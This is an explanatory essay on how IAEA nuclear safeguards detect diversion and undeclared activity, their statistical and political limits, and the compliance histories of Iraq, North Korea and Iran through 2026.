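Inspectors also make surprise visits. If they came on fixed dates, a state could borrow material from another plant, show it to them and return it afterwards. The IAEA can prevent this by inspecting both plants at the same time. At fuel plants, it can also ask the operator to send daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox, so the operator has to commit to each figure before it knows whether inspectors will come to check it.

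Enrichment plants need a different arrangement, because the design of their centrifuges is secret and could help another country make bombs. Inspectors measure the uranium that enters and leaves the centrifuge halls, and may go inside at short notice a limited number of times. There they can look for changes in the pipework and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. This is a practical way to handle the transparency-security trade-off, because inspectors see enough to detect high enrichment without needing to learn how the machines work.

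When Cochran was writing, inspectors could not verify a centrifuge plant's true capacity, according to the physicist Marvin Miller, whom he quotes. An operator could understate the capacity, bring in undeclared uranium after the inspectors had left, and make extra low enriched uranium. Samples wiped from surfaces would not reveal this, because the extra uranium would look just like the declared product. It would still be unsuitable for a bomb, but a secret plant would need to do much less work to enrich it the rest of the way.

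### From measurements to a conclusion

The IAEA sends the state the results of each inspection, usually within 60 days, and later a statement on the yearly balance. It investigates a discrepancy before treating it as a sign of cheating. Most plants have some discrepancies, and an innocent operator can often explain them by correcting a record or finding plutonium in a filter. If a discrepancy remains large after this, the IAEA treats it as a possible anomaly. It does the same with a refusal to let inspectors in or evidence of tampering with a camera.

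A group of IAEA staff then considers everything the agency knows about the state, and other staff review their findings. The agency publishes its conclusions in a yearly report. If inspectors have found no sign of diversion in a state that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes that the declared material remained in peaceful use. To conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, the IAEA also requires the state to have an Additional Protocol in force, which gives the agency wider access.

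Even a favourable conclusion is therefore a judgement based on samples, error limits and explanations. The IAEA aims for "credible assurances" and accepts that it cannot provide absolute assurance.

### Are the quantities too large?

Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The NRDC had argued that the significant quantities for direct-use material were about eight times too large, and should be about 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg for high enriched uranium. It estimated that a highly skilled designer could use 1 kg of plutonium to produce an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, which is small for a nuclear weapon.

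The NRDC's own estimates suggest a smaller difference for the states that worry inspectors most. It estimated that a state with little technical skill would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of high enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium also includes material lost during manufacture, so it is reasonable for a first, simple bomb but too high for a state with expert designers.

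Cochran found another inconsistency at the border between low and high enriched uranium. About 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or three significant quantities of high enriched uranium. Yet the timeliness goal for this material is one year, the same as for natural uranium, which needs far more enrichment to reach weapon grade.

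Inspectors would have to take many more measurements to detect smaller quantities. If a state needed only 1 kg, it could empty just one of the 100 cans, and inspectors would have to measure 90 instead of 26 to have the same chance of finding it. For 4 kg, they would have to measure 44. At the large reprocessing plant, lowering the 8 kg threshold would change little, because accounting there cannot detect even that much.

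### Are the goals too slow?

Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate that a well-prepared state could turn metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, citing the history of the Hiroshima bomb. The last batch of enriched uranium left the Oak Ridge factory in July 1945, and he calculates that Los Alamos finished the parts in nine days or less. He is therefore puzzled that the timeliness goal is one month. He also thinks that the three weeks allowed for some plutonium compounds is too long, since a small laboratory could reduce these compounds to metal in a few days.

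By his account, actual inspections were even less frequent than the goals implied, because the IAEA lacked money and some member states resisted. He also argues that the three-month goal for used fuel makes no sense in a country that runs a reprocessing plant. Such a country can take the separated plutonium it needs directly from the plant, and the loss would fall within the normal error of the accounts. He calculates that a country could divert a significant quantity without detection from a large plant in about a month, or from a pilot plant a tenth of the size in a year.

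The earlier figures largely support his claim for a single theft. But if the state took 8 kg every month, it would have 96 kg after a year, and the yearly balance would have about a one in three chance of raising an alarm. His calculation also considers only accounting, and the state would have to get past the cameras and monitors too.

Besides missing the target, monthly inspections can leave no warning margin at all. If a state takes plutonium metal the day after an inspection and has the weapon parts ready 10 days later, a visit on day 30 comes about 20 days too late. Daily inspections would not solve the problem, because other governments would have only 10 days to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out. Cochran likewise considers even the one-month goal far too short to allow for diplomacy, and doubts that the IAEA could write its report and refer the case to the UN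 Security Council in time.

The IAEA's conversion times describe the worst case, in which the state has already built everything else without being caught. A less prepared state would need longer, and even a prepared one would still have to transport the material and assemble the bomb. One bomb may also be too few to give a lasting advantage, so other governments could still respond after the parts were ready. The agency's stated aim is to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A government that expects to be exposed within weeks may decide not to cheat, even if exposure would come too late to stop it.

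This defence is convincing for low enriched uranium and for used fuel in a country without a reprocessing plant, where making a weapon would still take months. It is much weaker for separated plutonium and high enriched uranium, because a determined government could accept being caught and still finish the bomb. More inspections cannot add much time when the material can be made into a weapon within days. A state's neighbours would get more warning if it never held large amounts of such material.

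## How does the IAEA look for what a state has not declared?

Measurements, seals and cameras start from a list that the state itself draws up. Before 1991, Iraq kept a large weapons programme off its list, yet the IAEA's accounts for the country were in good order throughout.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. About twice a year, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel of its research reactors, and they found it in place. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium. Their main method sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, into a separate collector. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and dropped it soon afterwards as too expensive. Iraq was building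 a large plant to use it at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was also working on centrifuges and bomb design.

Accounting could not reveal any of this, because uranium that never enters the accounts does not change the material unaccounted for (MUF). Iraq also extracted uranium from its own phosphate ore, a stage of processing at which the full accounting rules did not apply.

Routine inspections covered only agreed points at declared sites. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds to do so, and almost all the information it had came from Iraq itself.

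After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract high enriched uranium from reactor fuel it had declared to the IAEA and build a bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Inspectors with much wider powers, helped by American intelligence, then uncovered the rest of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

### Wider declarations and wider access

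The IAEA's governments concluded that a state's declaration must be complete as well as correct. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places. North Korea refused such a demand the next year, which showed that the right was hard to use against an unwilling state. In May 1997 the Board approved the model for a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which a state can choose to add to its comprehensive agreement.

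A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. It must also describe its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Under the old rules, Iraq could have built a centrifuge factory without telling the IAEA, as long as no uranium was inside. A state could still lie in the longer declaration, but it would have to tell more lies, and each would have to be consistent with the evidence from inspectors, suppliers and satellites.

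The Additional Protocol also allows inspectors to make visits beyond the routine ones, known as complementary access. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site and want to see another building there. They don't need a suspicion to choose a building on a nuclear site, but at most other places they go to resolve a question or an inconsistency, after the state has had a chance to explain. The state may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others make weapons, provided the inspectors can still answer their question.

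This access would have let inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha. It is less useful for a secret plant far from any declared site, because inspectors must first know where to go. They also see a building only as it is on the day of the visit, and a state can remove documents and small machines in 24 hours.

### Traces, pictures and trade records

Removing every trace of uranium is hard because nuclear work releases particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on walls, floors and ducts. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory can find single particles and measure their isotopes. If an operator claims to enrich uranium to 5 per cent and the cloth carries particles enriched to 60 per cent, the claim is wrong or the particles came from somewhere else. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency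 of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 26 laboratories qualify for the network that analyses samples, including some in China, Russia and the United States. Regular comparisons between laboratories make it harder for one government to falsify a result unnoticed.

A particle does not show how much material was present, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment. Knowing its age would help to settle such questions. Chemists can in principle measure this, because uranium slowly builds up decay products again after it is purified. But a single particle contains very few of these atoms, and the agency's laboratories are still developing the technique.

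The IAEA's work in Iran shows the limits of sampling. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and the IAEA concluded that Iran had once used undeclared material there. But it could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards (Global Issues, *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, 2025). At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had levelled the ground. The IAEA (2025) says it stopped pursuing the matter in 2022 because Iran was supplying little information and too much time had passed.

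Satellite images help inspectors decide where to visit. The agency bought more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A series of images can show a new building, a buried hall under construction, or a cooling system running at a reactor that is supposed to be shut down. Some satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud, but none can see through a roof. Reactors are much harder to hide than centrifuge halls, which can look like ordinary warehouses because they are fairly small and give off little heat.

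Trade records can expose a purchase that does not fit a declaration. If a supplier reports selling reactor-grade graphite to a country that has declared no use for it, the IAEA can ask where the graphite went. Many goods used in nuclear work, such as strong steel, vacuum pumps and electronic controls, also have ordinary uses, so a suspicious order is rarely proof. A state may buy through front companies, as Iraq did, and parts it makes at home leave no export record.

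Each of these methods has weaknesses, but they are more useful together. A purchase can lead analysts to a building on a satellite image, and the image can give inspectors a reason to visit and take samples. A state that wants to hide a plant has to evade all of these methods for years.

### Intelligence from governments

Some of the best leads come from the intelligence services of member states, which can intercept messages, recruit insiders and use better satellites than the agency can afford. The IAEA's Statute invites members to share information they judge helpful. The agency has to test any document a government supplies, because the government may have forged it, misread it or chosen it for political effect.

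Analysts first look for errors in the document, such as a letter that names an official who had left his post by the date it was written. They compare its claims with trade records, images, scientific papers and the agency's own inspection results, and check whether two seemingly separate reports come from the same source. They then question the accused state and, if they can, send inspectors.

The best-known case of the IAEA rejecting a document it had been given came in March 2003, when it told the UN Security Council that letters describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. It had compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. By contrast, inspectors found some support for a claim Israel made in 2018. Its prime minister publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, one of the three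 sites where inspectors later found uranium particles. Accepting the laboratory result does not require trusting Israel, though the particles do not confirm everything Israel claimed about the site.

Critics object that few states can gather such intelligence and that those states decide what to pass on. The supplying state may also forbid the agency to show the original document to the accused state, which then has to answer a charge it cannot fully examine. Iran has long dismissed such documents as forgeries.

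Careful testing can catch false tips, but it cannot correct for tips that governments never send. If a government reports only on its enemies, the IAEA will look hardest at those enemies and miss a similar programme in a friendly country, even if every report is true. The agency can reduce this bias by using its own images, trade data and samples for every state. Refusing intelligence altogether would also be risky, because in Iraq the agency had relied on the state's own account and missed nearly everything. Supplied intelligence therefore seems defensible as a reason to look somewhere, but much weaker as the main evidence for an accusation.

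### Acquisition paths

The IAEA also has to decide how to divide its effort. It used to apply much the same inspection rules to all plants of a given type, so countries with many reactors, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, took up a large share of its time. It now plans a "state-level approach" for each country as a whole.

The planning begins with acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could get material for a bomb. On one path, the state might take natural uranium from a declared fuel plant, convert it at a secret plant, and enrich it at another secret plant. Another path might start with used reactor fuel. Analysts estimate how long the state would need to complete each path, given its industry and skills. The IAEA calls a path near term if it would take up to two years, medium term if it would take two to five years, and long term if it would take longer. Experts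 from member states helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that different analysts would reach similar estimates.

The IAEA then sets a detection goal for each path, with higher goals for paths that are short or involve material close to weapon grade. It divides each goal among the steps in the path and chooses inspections and other checks to meet it.

A simple example shows how this leads to different treatment. Suppose that two states have identical fuel plants, and that satellite images, trade data and other sources give the IAEA a 10 per cent chance of detecting a secret conversion plant and a 30 per cent chance of detecting a secret enrichment plant. If detection at each step is independent and inspectors have a chance d of detecting the diversion itself, the chance of detecting the path is

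1 − (1 − d) × 0.9 × 0.7.

State A already knows how to build centrifuges, so its path is short and the agency sets a goal of 70 per cent. State B would have to learn, so the agency sets a goal of 50 per cent. Solving for d gives 0.52 for A and 0.21 for B. If each plant keeps its uranium in 100 containers, and a state would have to empty eight of them, inspectors would have to measure nine containers in A and three in B.

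These goals and probabilities are invented. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a defector may reveal every step at once, and a state that hides one step well may also hide the others well.

Russia led the objections when the IAEA explained the concept to its members in the early 2010s, and Iran, Argentina, Brazil and others raised similar concerns. The old rules were wasteful, but a state could see that its neighbour's plant faced the same checks. Under the new approach, officials in Vienna would judge what each country was capable of, and their judgements might reflect politics or intelligence from Western governments. Russia also argued that the agency had gone ahead without proper approval from its members. Governments worry about being treated like State A, which receives three times as many measurements as State B without having done anything wrong.

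The IAEA answered with a long supplementary document in 2014 and has since standardised the method. It says it can "differentiate between States without discrimination" because it bases the differences on a state's technical capabilities, its type of agreement and the conclusion the agency has already reached about it. The revised procedure gives inspectors no new legal rights, and several levels of managers review each plan. Experts from Russia, Brazil and other countries helped with the standard estimates.

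By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states. The expected number of yearly visits and other field checks stayed the same or fell in nearly all of them, with a limited increase in only a few. This is good evidence against the fear that the method would bring a wave of new inspections. It is weaker evidence that the method is fair, because the IAEA had already found no sign of undeclared activity in any of the 45. The agency still has to adapt the method for states it knows less about, where disputes over judgement are more likely. It also sets detection targets under internal instructions, so a government cannot easily compare its own treatment with a rival's.

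### The broader conclusion

The finding that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use is officially called the "broader conclusion". According to a table published by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, it is based on inspectors having seen no indication that the state had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities.

The IAEA thus infers its conclusion from a search that found nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its neighbour has a secret programme, and that the IAEA would have a 50 per cent chance of finding one each year. After one year without a finding, the chance of a secret programme falls to 2.6 per cent, and after five years to 0.2 per cent. But if one secret programme in five would be of a kind that the agency's methods cannot detect, the chance never falls below about 1 per cent, however many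 years the agency searches with the same methods and finds nothing. Nobody knows what share of secret programmes those methods would be unable to detect.

Once a state has the broader conclusion, the IAEA can combine its measures and usually make fewer routine inspections at the state's declared plants. By JAEA's count, 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion for 2024 were under such "integrated safeguards". This saves effort but makes a mistaken conclusion more serious, since the agency may be watching a dishonest state's declared material less closely.

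The IAEA has to renew the conclusion every year. The United Arab Emirates received it for a fourth year in 2025, according to *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026). Ukraine did not receive it, because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of its material. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) stresses that Ukraine could not control these conditions and that the agency saw no sign of a weapons concern there.

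### How much of the world is covered?

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew a conclusion of some kind for 179. The figures below come from its Safeguards Statement for 2025, as reported in the Egyptian news article *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (El Balad).

| States | Number | What the IAEA concluded for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
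| The same agreements, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Iran | 1 | Declared material remained in peaceful use at places that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect; no conclusion on material it could not verify at attacked sites |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | 11 | No conclusion |
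| India, Israel and Pakistan, which accept safeguards on particular items | 3 | The safeguarded items remained in peaceful use |
| The five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected plants remained in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

Three other NPT members had not yet brought a comprehensive agreement into force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for the same number of states as in 2024, although one more state now had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA therefore still offers no assurance about undeclared material for well over half of the states with comprehensive agreements.

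Small quantities protocols are simplified arrangements for states with little or no nuclear material, and 99 states had one in June 2025. The original version, from 1974, suspended the state's duty to send a first report on its material and the agency's right to inspect. The Board called this a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text, but a state has to agree to the change. For 2023, the agency still drew conclusions for all 189 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For 2024, it stopped doing so for the 15 states that still had the old text. It did this because it had decided that seeing no sign of cheating means little if it has no right to look, not because it had discovered anything new about those states. The number of states with the old text fell to 11 in 2025 as more accepted the new one.

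In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and similar visits at more than 1,400 plants and other locations, or about two per location. Inspectors also collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. The agency has around 2,500 employees and 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Its planned operating budget for 2025 was €435.8 million, which also had to pay for its work on nuclear power, medicine and safety.

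The amount of material under safeguards grew by about a quarter between 2015 and 2025, and the number of locations by about a tenth. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) reports that budgets are strained and that the regular budget pays for inspections, while improvements depend increasingly on voluntary contributions from governments and other partners. It lists a way to determine the age of uranium and plutonium in environmental samples among the capabilities that most need outside support.

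## What happens after the IAEA finds a violation or loses access?

An inspector's finding protects nobody until a government acts on it. Ikle wrote about this problem in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He complained that people debating arms control focused on how to catch a violator and neglected what would happen next.

A government wronged by a treaty violation has reasons not to respond, because it would have to tell voters that the treaty had failed and ask them to pay for new weapons. In March 1935 Germany announced an army far larger than the Treaty of Versailles allowed, so Britain knew about the violation. Three months later it still signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent as large as Britain's.

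### The steps open to the IAEA

If a state cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA can request a special inspection. Romania's post-communist government invited one in 1992. The agency has demanded one from an unwilling state only once, in North Korea, and it cannot force a state to admit its inspectors.

The matter then goes to the Board, which consists of 35 governments. The Board can declare that some action by the state is "essential and urgent". It can also find that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, or that the state is in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off technical help and ask for supplied equipment back, but these penalties have little effect on a country that builds its own centrifuges.

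The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force. Either step needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so the Council is unlikely to take either against a violator that one of those five supports.

The Board has used its powers unevenly. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. It did find Libya in non-compliance that year, but reported the case to the Security Council for information only, because Libya had already agreed to give up its weapons programme. The agency also judged that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was very likely to have been a reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011, but the Council took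 no action.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and took samples of plutonium and waste.

Chemists could date the reprocessing because it removes americium-241 from the plutonium, and more then forms as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14 years. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in at least three different years, and the plutonium in the waste did not match what North Korea had shown the inspectors. The agency could tell that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one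 or two bombs.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two waste stores at Yongbyon, which might have shown whether North Korea had declared all its plutonium. American satellite images showed that North Korea had disguised the stores with earth and trees, and the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, presented the images to the Board. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

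North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it took effect. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how long each had been inside. That evidence would have helped show how much plutonium earlier fuel could have produced. The United States prepared a case for sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response.

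The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and its reprocessing plant under IAEA cameras and seals, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It did not have to let inspectors resolve the discrepancy they had found in its plutonium declaration in 1992 until much of the first new reactor was complete, and construction never reached that stage.

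The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea removed the seals, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the NPT. The Board again referred the case to the Council, which again imposed no sanctions. North Korea then extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, enough for several bombs. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme.

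Fourteen years passed between the discrepancy and the test, so detection came early enough, but other governments had no response they were willing to carry out. The Agreed Framework deserves some credit, since it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have supplied far more. But it left the rods and the reprocessing plant in place and the question about the first plutonium unanswered. Once North Korea decided to start again, it needed only months to do so.

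### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use. Inspectors visited Natanz the following February. Building the enrichment plant in secret did not break Iran's agreement, which at that time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But the agency found that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium.

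Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions, most of which imposed sanctions. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy, but by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

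In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges use), and run 5,060 old-model centrifuges at Natanz. Most of these limits lasted 10 or 15 years.

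The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon, from two to three months to at least a year. The limits roughly achieve this. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and making one significant quantity of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of them. If each old centrifuge did 0.9 units a year, the permitted machines would do about 4,550 a year and need 14 months. Starting with the permitted 300 kg of low enriched material would shorten that to about 12 months.

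Under the deal, inspectors had daily access to Natanz, where instruments measured enrichment continuously. Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol and had to settle any dispute over access to an undeclared site within 24 days. Inspectors could also track uranium from the ore onwards and count the main parts of new centrifuges, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of both uranium and centrifuge parts. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the Protocol and verifying the deal cost €10.4 million a year, including €4.6 million from voluntary contributions. If Iran had begun to break out at Natanz, inspectors would probably have noticed within days, leaving other governments most of a year to respond.

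The deal also kept Russia or China from using a veto to protect Iran from renewed sanctions. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), cancelled the six earlier resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. If any of the other governments in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the cancelled resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them cancelled. Any permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back.

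### From withdrawal to the strikes of June 2025

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that its limits on Iran's nuclear program would expire and that it did not cover missiles. The IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to its main commitments. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then exceeded them one after another.

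In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops where it made centrifuges. It also stopped sending the IAEA early design information for new plants, although the agency regards sending it as a legal obligation. Two months later Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants under the older safeguards agreement, so the agency could measure Iran's enriched uranium to within a few kilograms, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran owned.

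Inspectors were also still asking about the uranium particles they had found at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully on this amounted to non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, but it did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. On the same day Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June.

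Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and continued its strikes until 24 June. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Together, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

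IAEA Director General Grossi and Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the damaged ones. The six old Security Council resolutions came back into force later that month, after Britain, France and Germany had used the deal's mechanism for restoring them. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

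### The war of 2026 and the referral

In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Iran had already written that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

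The IAEA reported in June 2026 that attacks in the second war had also hit the sites of some nuclear facilities, though many news reports on the inspections mention only the strikes of June 2025. The agency's satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, and to the heavy water plant at Khondab, near Arak. The heavy water plant suffered severe damage, but it does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards.

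Most of the fighting ended in April, and for a few weeks diplomacy seemed to be working. Inspectors visited Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. On 17 June, Trump and Iranian president Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that would have let Iran dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. A week later, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency expected to return. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, and Iran said on 19 July that it was taking countermeasures. These dates come from the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

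The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not vote to refer it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. The same step had taken less than five months in 2005 and 2006. The Board put off the referral at five meetings to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

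Few people expected the Council to act. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto new sanctions. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* (2026), both countries also denied that the agency had any legal basis for its reports. They do not accept that the old resolutions were restored, and the 2015 resolution was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. Even if they are right, Iran's safeguards agreement does not depend on those resolutions and has no expiry date.

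Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026) reported him as saying that satellite images and other remote monitoring had shown no sign that Iran was repairing the bombed facilities, but that "nothing replaces access". On 13 November the agency told its members in another report that it had visited Bushehr twice in three months and no other nuclear facility in Iran. At the Board's meeting the following week, the Western governments again pressed Iran to let inspectors return. On 2 December The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, was still calling for access to the same sites.

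### What the agency no longer knows

The table shows the IAEA's estimate of Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride on 13 June 2025. Iran held another 834 kg of enriched uranium in other forms. The last two columns give upper limits because they assume that all the uranium in each group was at the top of its range.

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
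| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 0.5 as low enriched, 1.5 as high enriched |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

The last row matters most because 60 per cent uranium needs little further enrichment. With the 5,060 centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed, Iran would need about a year to make one significant quantity of 90 per cent uranium from the permitted stock, but only about five days from 60 per cent material, not counting the time to set up the machines. Some uranium-235 stays behind in the waste, so the whole 60 per cent stock would yield nine or ten significant quantities. Iran would still have to make the metal parts and build the rest of the weapon.

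The June 2025 figure is reliable, and all the serious uncertainty comes from what has happened since. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Even if that estimate were completely wrong, the error would be about a fifth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors lost continuity of knowledge over the cylinders holding this uranium on 13 June 2025, when the attacks began. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of such material within one month, but by its November report inspectors had been without that knowledge for seventeen months. Iran may have moved some cylinders, the bombs may have buried or burst others, and the rest may be where they were. The agency does not know how much of the uranium is in each group.

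The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times. If exactly 200 kg is there, the other 240 kg would contain nearly six significant quantities. In March, Grossi said that a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The fourth enrichment plant (IFEP) is also a concern because the agency "does not know IFEP's exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the November report quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

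A search without Iran's help would be very difficult. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the 60 per cent stock weighs about 650 kg and has a volume of about 130 litres, less than a full bathtub. Iran has to divide it among small cylinders to prevent a chain reaction, and people can move these in ordinary vehicles and keep them indoors, where satellites cannot track them.

Even with full access, inspectors would have to find and remeasure each cylinder and account for any missing material. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so they would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the stock to bring the missing amount below that. This may be impossible at a bombed plant. Gas leaking from a burst cylinder reacts with moisture in the air and leaves a powder in the rubble, and nobody could recover and weigh all of it. Iran could honestly report such a loss,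 or falsely report one to cover a diversion, and the measurements might look the same in both cases.

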